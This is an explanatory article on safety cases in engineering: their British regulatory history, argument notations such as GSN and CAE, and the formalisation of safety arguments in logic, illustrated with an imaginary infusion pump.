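# Formal and informal argument in safety cases

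## What a safety case is and how one is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write them, usually because a regulator or customer requires one before the system enters service. An assurance case is the same kind of document for any property, such as security or reliability. Most safety cases are written in ordinary language, often with a diagram of the argument in either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. Developers of advanced AI systems have recently taken up the idea too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies whose safety frameworks include safety cases.

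Many later writers repeat the definition of a safety case in UK Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007). The contractor must produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Whether a case is compelling or comprehensible depends on who reads it, unlike whether its reasoning is valid. A change that improves one of these qualities can worsen another. For example, a page of symbolic logic may be easier to check but harder for a hospital manager to read.

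The Ministry of Defence considers a system safe when someone has shown that its risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and that it meets whatever fixed rules apply to it. A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, traces this test to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee.

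### Windscale, Piper Alpha and after

The practice began in British nuclear regulation. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which brought in licensing, and revised it in 1965. Most accounts date the formal duty to write a safety case to the 1965 Act, though Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, puts the first use of such cases for reactor design in the 1950s. Early safety cases were narratives that described the design and gave the designers' reasons for it.

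In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the idea a general rationale. It argued that whoever creates a risk should control it, that regulations should set goals, and that the effort put into control should be proportionate to the risk. In 1974 an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community began to require a "safety report" from hazardous sites. The North Sea oil industry stayed under an older system of work permits until 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, as Thompson and Taylor point out in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that each operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations.

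New regulations extended safety cases to Britain's railways in 1994. The King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash had already changed how the railways assessed risk. The regulations were also needed because privatisation was splitting one railway into many companies, and someone had to show that the parts still fitted together safely. In 1996, the second issue of Standard 00-56 made safety cases an essential part of British defence procurement.

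The term "structured" reflects a change that began in the late 1970s, when British engineers were evaluating an American reactor design that relied more on computers, even for its emergency shutdown. They had no good way to fit a computer into a narrative, and according to Rushby they solved this by adding an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. The practice spread slowly. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid report in *Safety Case Development* that, in the industrial cases they had studied by the mid-1990s, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract the argument, though it was often convincing.

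It is hard to show whether safety cases have made anyone safer. Reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the Cullen reforms, according to Rushby, but a fall after a disaster of that size could have many causes. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Industries adopted safety cases because stating one's reasoning seems plainly better than leaving it unstated. But the official review of the Nimrod military aircraft accident found serious fault with a safety case that specialists had written and checked.

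### Goals and methods

A regulator can tell a company what to do or what to achieve. In 1862, 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery when a broken beam blocked the only shaft, and Parliament then required at least two outlets for every seam. This rule is prescriptive because it says what to do, and an inspector can check it by counting the outlets. Its weakness is that it responds to a past accident, and Rushby objects that such rules do nothing to anticipate new kinds of failure, which matter more as systems become less like their predecessors.

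Under a goal-setting rule, the regulator states the required result, and the company chooses how to achieve it and must justify that choice in a safety case. Most conditions in a British nuclear site licence are of this kind, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide*.

Some standards fall in between. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software and lets developers choose how to meet them, but does not explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software safe. Aircraft certification does not require a safety case, and airliners are very safe, so an explicit argument cannot be the only way to achieve safety. Rushby accepts this safety record but doubts how far it applies to new kinds of system and new techniques for checking them.

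Letting companies choose their own arguments and kinds of evidence makes more work for the regulator. Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors had poorly defined criteria for accepting a safety case. They cite Steinzor, who opposed bringing the British system to the American petrochemical industry, arguing that the American regulator lacked the resources to run it.

### Building a case for an infusion pump

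An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a set rate. Rushby notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires a safety case from companies seeking clearance for such a pump. The example here is an imaginary pump, with imaginary test results, for adult patients on ordinary hospital wards.

The first step is to decide what the safety case covers. Under Standard 00-56 the contractor must define the system, its limits and its operating environment, and a "system" can include staff and procedures as well as equipment. For the pump, the makers must decide whether the system includes the tubing and the nurse who types in the rate, and which wards the pump is meant for. A case written for those wards does not cover the same pump in an ambulance or a patient's home.

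Next the makers look for hazards, which are states of the system that may lead to an accident. Air in the line is a hazard, and the accident is the bubble reaching the patient's bloodstream and doing harm. Wilson and colleagues hold that no single search method is powerful enough, so engineers have several. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design asking what would follow from too much flow, too little, or none. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from the failure of each part and works forward to its consequences. For this pump the makers find three hazards: too high a dose, air in the line, and stopping without an alarm. They record all three in a hazard log, which they keep current.

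For each hazard, the makers estimate how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The Ministry of Defence requires a record of every assumption, figure and calculation behind the estimate, so that someone else can reconstruct it. Wilson and colleagues had found that analysts often left out their formulas. The makers then compare the estimates with criteria agreed in advance. Some risks are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, some are low enough to need no further action, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

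When a risk is too high, the makers have to reduce it, and Standard 00-56 gives an order of preference for doing so. The first choice is to remove the hazard, the second is an engineered safeguard, and the last is a measure that depends on people, such as training. Nobody can remove the possibility of overdose from a machine that delivers drugs, so this pump gets a dose limiter in its software, a detector that stops the flow when it senses air, and an alarm. Each safeguard leads to a safety requirement, and the makers record the link between that requirement and its hazard.

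| Hazard | Safety requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too high a dose | The pump never delivers more than the limit | A machine-checked proof that the dose limiter never exceeds its limit |
| Air in the line | The detector senses the air and stops the flow | 1,000 bench trials of the air detector with no miss |
| Stopping without an alarm | Whenever the pump stops, an alarm sounds and staff notice it | Tests of the alarm in a simulated ward |

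The right-hand column lists only reports. The argument is the part of the case that explains why these reports are together enough to call the pump safe, and it has to account for how different they are. The machine-checked proof, a mathematical proof that a computer program has confirmed line by line, covers every input the limiter could receive. But it concerns only the limiter, and would still hold if a nurse had typed in the wrong limit. The bench trials used a real detector, but only 1,000 times and never on a patient. The alarm tests involved people, who knew or may have guessed that the ward was a simulation.

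The Ministry of Defence also asks for diverse evidence, so that a mistake in one item does not undermine the whole argument, and for more and better evidence where the risk is greater. The pump's case is thin by that measure because it uses only one kind of evidence for each hazard.

Someone outside the team must then examine the safety case. On defence projects, the ministry may appoint an independent safety auditor, and the contractor may reject a nominee who works for a direct competitor. Under the ministry's current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), staff should keep trying to refute the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life. The conclusion of a safety case can legitimately be that the system is not safe enough, and the person responsible for the system must then decide whether anyone may use it.

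The safety case has to be kept up to date throughout the system's life. It should be reviewed after repairs, new uses, accident reports, or a change in who manages safety, and when the system stays in service beyond its intended lifespan. If a hospital reported that the pump's detector had missed a bubble, the makers would have to investigate and, if the report was correct, fix the pump and revise the case.

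In practice these steps overlap. An early case consists largely of intentions, and the team adds evidence as the design matures. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, warns that without critical review at this stage, a hopeful claim can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because the team looks only for evidence that fits it. Leaving the case until the end also causes problems. Wilson and colleagues found that companies often treated it as a matter of presentation once construction was over, and so failed to capture the judgement that had gone into the design.

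### Who has to be able to read it

Wilson and colleagues name developers, assessors, customers, regulators, operators, the designers of neighbouring systems, and victims. For the pump, these could be a software engineer who knows proof tools, a regulator, a purchasing manager, the nurses, and after an accident the patient's family and their lawyer. They want different things from the document. A customer trades safety off against cost and function, while a regulator cares mainly about safety. One partial remedy in the ASEMS guidance is to write more than one summary of the case, with a short one for the official who signs it and a much more technical one for the regulator.

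Lord Cullen thought a safety case should first assure the company operating the installation that it has been systematic, and satisfy the regulator second. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for British nuclear inspectors, similarly calls the company with the legal duty the "owner and prime user" and says the case should make sense to everyone who uses it. ONR also expects companies to disclose where they used artificial intelligence to draft the text or compile the arguments.

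### The vocabulary of argument

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement that the case tries to support, such as "the detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line". *Evidence* is a record of what people have observed, measured or worked out, such as the log of the 1,000 bench trials. An *argument step* is the move from evidence, or from lower claims, to the claim above them. Going from the trial log to the claim about the detector is one step. Going from that claim and the two others at its level to "the pump is safe enough for adult wards" is another. The whole case is a hierarchy of these steps, with the evidence at the bottom.

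A step is *deductive* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, if all the drug passes through the limiter, and the limiter never lets through more than the limit, then the patient never gets more than the limit. A step is *inductive* if its premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. If the detector caught the air in 1,000 trials, it will probably catch the air on the ward, but the next bubble may be smaller than any the testers tried. In order of preference, the ASEMS guidance ranks deductive arguments first, inductive ones second, and those that rest on expert opinion or custom last. However, most of what engineers learn from testing is inductive, and Rushby points out that there is no generally accepted way to grade the strength of an inductive argument, so reviewers have to use their own judgement.

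Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "Every pump with a blue case is safe, this pump has a blue case, so this pump is safe" is valid but useless, because a blue case doesn't make a pump safe. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true, as in "Every motor can fail, this pump has a motor, so this pump has a part that can fail." The Ministry of Defence left "valid" out of its list of definitions, and if a reader takes the word in the logician's sense, even the blue-case argument counts as valid. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group distinguishes the two terms. In its usage, an argument can be valid while some of its claims still lack evidence, but the case is not yet sound.

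### The hazard nobody listed

The top step of the pump's argument goes from the claims about dose, air and alarm to the conclusion that every hazard is under control. This step is valid only with a further premise, that the pump has no other hazards. The step is sound only if that premise is true, which none of the evidence in the table addresses. For example, a seam in the casing could trap spilled fluid and carry infection from one patient to the next, even if the proof was correct, the detector caught its bubbles and the alarm brought a nurse. Another 10,000 bench trials would strengthen the claim about air without supporting the premise that there are no other hazards.

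Rushby traces the difficulty to the words "everything that could go wrong", which describe a potentially infinite space that engineers have to explore with finite resources. The Ministry of Defence accepts this limit, requiring its contractors to identify all hazards only "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to show that they searched adequately and with suitable techniques. A careful search by experienced people using several methods, together with incident reports from similar pumps, makes a fourth hazard less likely. But that is an inductive argument about the search, and no measurement of the pump itself will make it deductive.

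## Argument diagrams and three meanings of "formal"

Diagrams of safety arguments owe much to Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who set out a general layout for arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his model, an arguer supports a claim with *grounds*, which are particular facts. A *warrant* is the general rule that leads from the grounds to the claim, and *backing* is the support for that rule. A *qualifier* states how sure the arguer is, and a *rebuttal* states when the claim would not hold. Studypedia's *Argumentation*, a handout from Aarhus University, pairs each part with questions, such as "When does my claim not apply?" for the rebuttal.

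The pump makers' argument about air in the line could look like this:

- Claim: the detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line.
- Grounds: it did so in all 1,000 bench trials.
- Warrant: a detector that catches every bubble on the bench will also catch them on a ward.
- Backing: the testers used bubbles of the sizes that hospitals have reported.
- Qualifier: very probably.
- Rebuttal: unless the bubble is smaller than any in the trials.

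The warrant is the part that authors most easily leave out, because the step from bench to ward seems obvious to them.

Researchers at the University of York began work on GSN in the early 1990s and drew heavily on Toulmin, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). They kept his separation of claims, evidence and the reasoning that joins them. But core GSN has no symbol for a qualifier or a rebuttal, and the group added symbols for challenging an argument only in version 3.

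### The pump in GSN

GSN has six main elements. It calls a claim a "goal" and a reference to evidence a "solution".

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, as a noun phrase |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A definition, an explanation or a reference to a document |
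| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves without support |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for including or wording a goal, or for using a strategy |

Two kinds of arrow connect them. *SupportedBy*, with a solid head, runs from a goal to a strategy, a solution or another goal, and from a strategy to a goal. *InContextOf*, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as unfinished. Arrows may not form a loop, since a goal would then support itself.

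In the outline below, each indented line represents an element with an arrow pointing to it from its parent.

- Goal G1: The pump is safe enough for adult patients on ordinary hospital wards.
  - Context C1: The definition of "safe enough" in the safety plan.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over each hazard in the hazard log.
    - Context C2: The hazard log.
    - Assumption A1: The hazard log lists every hazard of the pump.
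    - Justification J1: The pump can harm a patient only through one of its hazards.
    - Goal G2: The pump never delivers more than the dose limit.
      - Solution Sn1: Machine-checked proof of the dose limiter.
    - Goal G3: The detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line.
      - Solution Sn2: Log of 1,000 bench trials.
    - Goal G4: Whenever the pump stops, an alarm sounds and staff notice it.
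      - Solution Sn3: Report of the alarm tests in a simulated ward.

A context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, so the author need not repeat it. A justification applies only to that one element.

A1 is the premise that no unlisted hazard exists. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses nearly the same statement, "All credible hazards have been identified", as an example of an assumption. GSN shows this premise explicitly in the argument but does not require evidence for assumptions. A more careful author could turn A1 into a fifth goal and cite the records of the hazard search as evidence.

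The solid arrows also have a stronger meaning than they appear to. Under the standard, an arrow from a goal to a solution means that the evidence is "sufficient to establish the truth" of the goal. The proof of the dose limiter comes close to this, provided that all the drug passes through the limiter. The bench trials don't, because they only make G3 likely. Both arrows look the same, whereas Toulmin's qualifier would have distinguished them. An author can mark an arrow with a small black square, which refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting that step. The working group also warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

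### The pump in CAE

CAE is simpler. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, published by the consultancy that developed the notation, lists three elements: claims, evidence, and arguments, which describe the approach to supporting a claim. The pump's case becomes:

- Claim: The pump is safe enough for adult patients on ordinary hospital wards.
  - Argument: Consider each hazard in turn, and whether there are any others.
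    - Claim: The pump never delivers more than the dose limit.
      - Evidence: Machine-checked proof of the dose limiter.
    - Claim: The detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line.
      - Evidence: Log of 1,000 bench trials.
    - Claim: Whenever the pump stops, an alarm sounds and staff notice it.
      - Evidence: Report of the alarm tests in a simulated ward.
    - Claim: The pump has no other hazards.
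      - Evidence: Records of the hazard search.

Definitions and scope go into the text of the claim. None of CAE's three elements is for assumptions, so the makers must either state "no other hazards" as a claim, which then visibly needs evidence, or mention it in the text of another element, where a reader may miss it. Adelard lets authors omit the argument element when the intended readers will understand the step without it. This saves space but can hide a warrant that is obvious only to the authors. A later version of CAE restricts argument steps to a few standard kinds, called building blocks.

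### Modules, patterns and a shared format

Real arguments are much larger than the pump's. Denney and Pai report in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* that one slice of a safety case for an unmanned aircraft contained over 500 elements. GSN therefore lets authors divide an argument into modules. Suppose another company supplies the pump's air detector and writes a module about it. The pump makers can then replace G3 with an *away goal*, a box that repeats the supplier's claim and names the module that supports it. They can also write a *contract*, which records how claims in one module support a goal in another.

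Dividing an argument into modules is risky because the modules may assume different contexts. By linking to an away goal, the pump makers assert that the supplier's conditions are consistent with their own. If the supplier tested the detector only with clear saline, and the wards also use the pump for a cloudy liquid feed, the combined argument may fail even though each module is sound.

A *pattern* is a reusable argument with blanks. The pump's three branches could all come from one pattern with the goal "{Safeguard} controls {hazard}", supported by the solution "{test report}". Additional symbols show that a branch may repeat, that it is optional, or that the author must choose among several. The standard also calls for a written description of each pattern, including its purpose, when it applies and what work remains after using it. Authors normally must fill in every blank before they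 deliver the argument. Patterns save effort and pass on experience, but an author can fill in the blanks without asking whether the pattern suits the system.

Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, found that the makers of GSN tools had each defined the notation in their own way, so one tool might not read another's diagram files. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is meant to be a common format. A metamodel specifies what kinds of parts a model may contain and how they may connect. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes SACM. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.4 as a beta, dated September 2026.

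An SACM file can hold the argument, a controlled vocabulary and records of the documents that serve as evidence. Wei and colleagues consider SACM more expressive than GSN or CAE, partly because it can link an item of evidence to the actual file or model, while GSN and CAE only describe it in words. They helped to write SACM and include the originators of GSN, so they know both well but are not neutral judges. A program that translates between GSN and SACM has to reverse the arrows, because in SCSC's mapping a GSN arrow runs from a claim to its support, while the matching SACM link runs from the support to the claim. Otherwise, the translated argument would show claims supporting their own premises.

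### Words instead of diagrams

Wei and colleagues give the usual case against prose, that it can be ambiguous and badly organised and that cross-references interrupt it. Their main objection is that it is hard to make sure everyone involved understands the argument in the same way. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations* (2008), replied that diagrams suit people who think visually but may confuse or put off those who, like him, prefer words. He pointed out that lawyers and philosophers, whose work depends on careful argument, have tried diagrams and mostly kept to prose. In an earlier study he had worked on, the clearest safety case was the one in prose.

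Holloway wrote out one safety argument in five textual forms. In plain prose, the pump makers might write, "We know the pump stops for air because its detector caught every bubble in 1,000 trials." In structured prose, they would state the role of each part, as in "The evidence for the claim that the detector stops the flow is the log of 1,000 bench trials." An outline has numbered claims with their support indented beneath them. The fourth form has two columns, statements and reasons, like a school geometry proof, though Holloway used "establish" instead of "prove" because safety arguments are rarely deductive. The fifth uses nested brackets like those of the programming language LISP, as in `(claim DetectorWorks (evidence BenchTrials))`. Heavner and Holloway (2017) later proposed two more forms, one like a monograph and one based on tables.

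Holloway predicted that text would become the main way to write and analyse safety arguments, with diagrams in a supporting role. This has not happened so far. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) still call GSN the most widely used notation. However, some authors now write their GSN as text. *Syntax in YAML*, from the manual of an open-source tool, explains how to write each element and its links in a plain-text file.

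Neither side had tested its preference when Holloway wrote. He had not evaluated his five forms, and he thought a fair experiment would be very difficult to design. The experimenter would have to decide, for example, whether failing to convince readers of a true claim is worse than convincing them of a false one. The second error seems worse for a safety case, and a test of how quickly people read a diagram would not detect it.

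### Three meanings of "formal"

People often call GSN diagrams "semi-formal", and some researchers want to make safety arguments fully formal. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) distinguishes three things "formal" could mean. The first is a *specified syntax*, a set of rules for which parts an argument may contain and how they may connect. The second is the use of *symbols in place of words*. In Graydon's example, "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground" becomes "¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en", where ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The third is *deduction in place of induction*, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion.

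An argument can have any one of these properties without the other two:

- **Specified syntax only.** The GSN branch about air follows fixed rules for its shapes and arrows. But the boxes contain ordinary English, and the step from 1,000 trials to "whenever air enters the line" is inductive.
- **Symbols only.** An engineer's rough note might read "caught(1), caught(2), …, caught(1000), so caught(b) for every b". The note uses symbols, but nobody has laid down rules for the form of the argument, and the next bubble could still get through.
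- **Deduction only.** The earlier argument that the patient never gets more than the limit, because all the drug passes through the limiter, is deductive even when someone says it aloud, with neither symbols nor a special notation.

These properties also bring different benefits. Rules about shapes help a computer draw, search and check a diagram. Symbols can remove some ambiguity, although someone still has to explain in words what each symbol means. Deduction removes doubt about a step, but not about its premises. Graydon shows this with an argument that all hazards are under control because engineers searched adequately for hazards and controlled all those they found. Replacing "searched adequately" with "found every hazard" makes the argument deductive, but only moves the doubt from the step into the premise. A1 has the same effect in the pump's diagram.

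### Writing the syntax down exactly

The GSN standard describes its syntax in English, which a programmer has to translate into exact rules before a computer can check a diagram. Denney and Pai did this for AdvoCATE, a tool they developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. They define an argument structure as ⟨N, l, →⟩:

- N is the set of nodes. The pump's GSN diagram has 12.
- l is a family of labelling functions. One gives each node a type: goal, strategy, evidence, assumption, justification or context. Another gives its text, and two more record its development status and any extra data.
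- → is the connection relation. G1 → S1 means that an arrow runs from G1 to S1. The pump's diagram has 11 such connections.

The definition needs only one kind of arrow, because the type of the node at the far end shows whether the arrow means support or context. Denney and Pai then add conditions. For example, the top node must be a goal, and arrows may leave only goals and strategies. Another condition concerns what a goal may connect to:

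If n → m and type(n) = goal, then type(m) ∈ {strategy, evidence, assumption, justification, context}.

The set on the right does not include "goal", so no goal may connect directly to another goal. The pump's diagram passes because S1 stands between G1 and the three goals below it. If the makers deleted S1 and drew arrows straight from G1 to G2, G3 and G4, a program with this rule would reject the new diagram, even though the GSN standard explicitly lets one goal support another.

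Graydon found the same rule in earlier papers by Denney and colleagues and treated it as an error in their formalisation. Denney and Pai explain in a footnote that they deliberately made the definition strict so that authors must spell out why the lower goals support the higher one. They add that people often break the rule in practice, and their tool accepts both conventions. Their strict definition also prevents two goals from sharing an item of evidence, which GSN allows.

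The ban on direct links between goals is a reasonable house rule, because it forces authors to state a warrant, but it is wrong as a definition of GSN. Even a computer that applied the rule perfectly could not detect this error, because it would have nothing to compare the rule with, so someone has to check the formal definition against the English standard. Any new encoding of the notation needs the same check. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), for example, turns version 3 into an ontology, a machine-readable set of categories and relations.

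### What a syntax checker can catch

A syntax checker can find an arrow between the wrong kinds of element, a loop, or a claim with no path to any evidence. These checks are useful in an argument with 500 elements, where a missing branch is easy to overlook. But the checker will find a circular argument only if the arrows form a loop. If the makers supported "the detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line" with another box that read "air in the line always makes the detector halt the pump", the claim would be supporting itself, but the checker would process them as two different goals.

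Typed patterns add a check on what authors enter by allowing only one kind of entry in each blank. In an example from Matsuno and Taguchi that Graydon quotes, a program rejects "Railway hazards" as an entry for "System X" because hazards are not a system. Types can also limit numbers, for example by requiring a figure for processor use to be between 0 and 100%. For the pump's pattern, "{Safeguard} controls {hazard}", a program could reject "The hazard log controls air in the line", because a log is not a safeguard. But it would accept the false claim "The air detector controls too high a dose", because it names a safeguard and a hazard in the right places. Graydon knew of no evidence that authors often make the mistakes these checks catch.

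A diagram can follow every rule and still argue badly, because the rules do not cover what the sentences mean. Take the earlier argument that a pump is safe because it has a blue case:

- Goal: The pump is safe enough for adult wards.
  - Strategy: Argue from the colour of the case.
    - Goal: The pump has a blue case.
      - Solution: Photograph of the pump.

This satisfies even Denney and Pai's strict definition. The top node is a goal, a strategy separates the two goals, and the only branch ends in evidence, which may be genuine. Gurr objected in *Argument Representation for Dependable Computer-Based Systems* (2002) that most such notations give little help in judging whether an argument is valid or strong.

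Symbols and deduction allow a computer to check the reasoning, but ambiguous words can still cause errors. Graydon gives an example in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The premises are that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that if a kind of thing is next to something, so is each thing of that kind. Prolog correctly derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. A human reader sees at once that Desert Bank is a financial company, so the premise about riverbanks doesn't apply to it.

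## Translating a safety argument into logic

A program cannot determine which meaning of "bank" a premise uses, but it can check what follows from the premises once people have settled them. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) proposed dividing the work of review this way. The makers of a system would write the upper part of its safety argument in symbolic logic, a proof checker would check the reasoning, and people would judge the premises. He doubted that people could reliably do both jobs. He imagined changing a sound safety case slightly so that it became unsound, and asked how confident anyone could be that a reviewer would notice. He also thought computers would be well suited to checking the reasoning, because safety arguments are large but simple.

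*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) names two kinds of doubt a reviewer can have. *Logic doubt* concerns the reasoning, such as whether the pump's safety follows from the claims about dose, air and alarm. *Epistemic doubt* concerns what people know, such as whether the hazard log is complete. Rushby holds that these are the only two kinds, and that a proof checker can largely remove logic doubt. He quotes Leibniz, who hoped that philosophers would one day settle their disputes by saying "let us calculate", but calculation cannot settle whether the premises are true. Rushby had also used a proof program to check a version of the ontological argument, which tries to prove by logic that God exists. The proof is formally correct, and he expects it to make most readers examine the premises closely.

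### The pump's argument as a proof

The top of the pump's argument needs four symbols:

- H(x): x is a hazard of the pump on adult wards.
- I(x): the makers have identified x.
- M(x): the makers manage x, by removing it or reducing its risk to a tolerable level.
- S: the pump is safe enough for adult wards.

In the formulas, ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The argument has three premises:

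- **P1.** ∀x (H(x) → I(x)). The makers have identified every hazard.
- **P2.** ∀x ((H(x) ∧ I(x)) → M(x)). They manage every hazard that they have identified.
- **P3.** (∀x (H(x) → M(x))) → S. If they manage every hazard, the pump is safe enough.

P1 is assumption A1 from the GSN diagram, and P3 corresponds to justification J1. The proof takes six lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
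| 1 | H(a) | Suppose that some thing, a, is a hazard |
| 2 | I(a) | P1 and line 1 |
| 3 | M(a) | P2 and lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | H(a) → M(a) | Supposing H(a) led to M(a) |
| 5 | ∀x (H(x) → M(x)) | Line 4 holds whatever a is |
| 6 | S | P3 and line 5 |

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept S. But if a reviewer deletes P1, line 2 no longer follows and the proof fails. The conclusion might still follow by another proof. The reviewer can show that it doesn't by giving a *countermodel*, a possible situation in which the remaining premises are all true and the conclusion is false. In one countermodel, the seam in the pump's casing can spread infection and nobody has noticed.

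| Thing | Hazard? H(x) | Identified? I(x) | Managed? M(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high a dose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air in the line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping without an alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infection from the casing seam | Yes | No | No |

Suppose also that S is false, so the pump is not safe enough. P2 is true, because the makers manage all three of the hazards they identified. P3 is also true, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and here the first part, that the makers manage every hazard, is false. So P2 and P3 can both be true of an unsafe pump.

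This does not show that the real pump is unsafe. P2 and P3 would also be true if the seam existed but caused infections so rarely that the pump was still safe enough. The deletion test identifies the premises the conclusion depends on, but reviewers still have to work out which ones to worry about. Deleting P2 or P3 also makes the proof fail, although P1 is probably the hardest of the three to support.

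### How a reviewer's approval becomes an axiom

Rushby connects a premise like P1 to the document that supports it. Adapted to the pump, his method gives:

`good_doc(search_records) → ∀x (H(x) → I(x))`

This means that if the records of the hazard search are good enough, the makers have identified every hazard. The prover cannot assess the records, so a reviewer does. If the reviewer finds them good enough, they add a second line, `good_doc(search_records)`, as an axiom, a statement the prover uses without proof. The prover can then derive P1. Otherwise, it cannot derive P1 or anything that depends on it.

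Rushby admits that this deduction is trivial. He values it because it records that a document exists, what the document is meant to support, and that someone has judged it adequate. Separate versions of `good_doc` could distinguish the developers' judgement from that of outside evaluators.

The evidence about the three known hazards enters in the same way. For example, `good_doc(trial_log) → M(air)` connects the 1,000 bench trials to the claim that the makers manage air in the line. The inference from 1,000 trials to every bubble on a ward is still inductive, but it is now part of a premise, which the prover does not check. Even the machine-checked proof of the dose limiter would enter as another approved document, unless the makers connected the two proofs more closely.

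Rushby describes such a line as a proof rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. He thinks the best way to reduce epistemic doubt is to break long comments into smaller claims with explicit reasoning between them. The pump makers could replace `M(air)` with claims that the detector senses every bubble above a certain size, that the flow stops within a certain time, and that smaller bubbles do not harm adults. He also prefers simple limits to detailed simulations. In his example, engineers can judge a car's maximum stopping distance more easily than the equations for its braking from moment to moment.

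Rushby would have written P1 differently, because the formula ranges over everything that might be a hazard. He thinks this wrongly suggests an objective collection of potential hazards, from which engineers only have to pick the real ones. He instead equates the set of all hazards with a particular list, as in `allhazards(claim, pump, wards) = {dose, air, silent_stop}`, and leaves it to human judgement to justify the list. The two versions are almost logically equivalent, but the second makes it clearer that somebody decided what to put on the list.

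### Trying it in a theorem prover

Rushby tested the method on the small argument that Holloway had written out in five textual forms. The argument concerns a control system with three hazards. PVS, a theorem prover from the research institute SRI, checked it in seconds and listed the axioms and approvals it had used. In a second paper, *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), Rushby describes a gap he found while translating the argument. One paragraph of the prose reported how rigorously the developers had built the software, but did not connect this to the hazards. A reader can miss such a gap, but translation exposes it because a prover cannot use a fact that isn't connected to the rest of the argument.

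Holloway's argument was only a teaching example. Rushby wrote that theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in his own seemingly obvious arguments, but that he did not know whether bad logic was a threat in real safety cases. He called for experiments to test whether formalisation helps.

The second 2013 paper also gives each premise p a condition d, which Rushby calls a defeater. The premise becomes ¬d → p, or "p, unless d". While d is false, the prover can use p. A reviewer who doubts p sets d to true and runs the proof again.

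He imagines a review of Holloway's control system, which has a primary and a secondary protection system. The reviewers worry that both might fail together. The developers add joint failure to the list of hazards, with a premise that handling the two hazards separately is enough to handle them together. The reviewers switch this premise off, and the proof fails. The developers then add evidence that a similar combination has worked elsewhere, and the proof succeeds. But the reviewers doubt that the two settings are similar enough, so they switch off the new premise too, and the proof fails again. Finally, the developers argue that the two lines of support are enough together, even though each has flaws. The reviewers accept this and add a premise that at most one of the two doubts is right, and the prover can again derive that the system is safe.

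The switches clearly record who doubted what. But the prover confirms safety at the end only because the reviewers chose to accept the last premise. The two doubts could both be right, and PVS cannot check whether they are. A team under pressure could repair any failed proof by adding a convenient premise, so someone has to review the additions as critically as the original argument.

Premises can also contradict each other. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If one axiom stated that the makers manage air in the line and another that they don't, a prover could derive that the pump is safe and also that it is unsafe. Rushby therefore wants a program to check that the premises are consistent for each setting of the switches.

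### Formal outer arguments and informal inner ones

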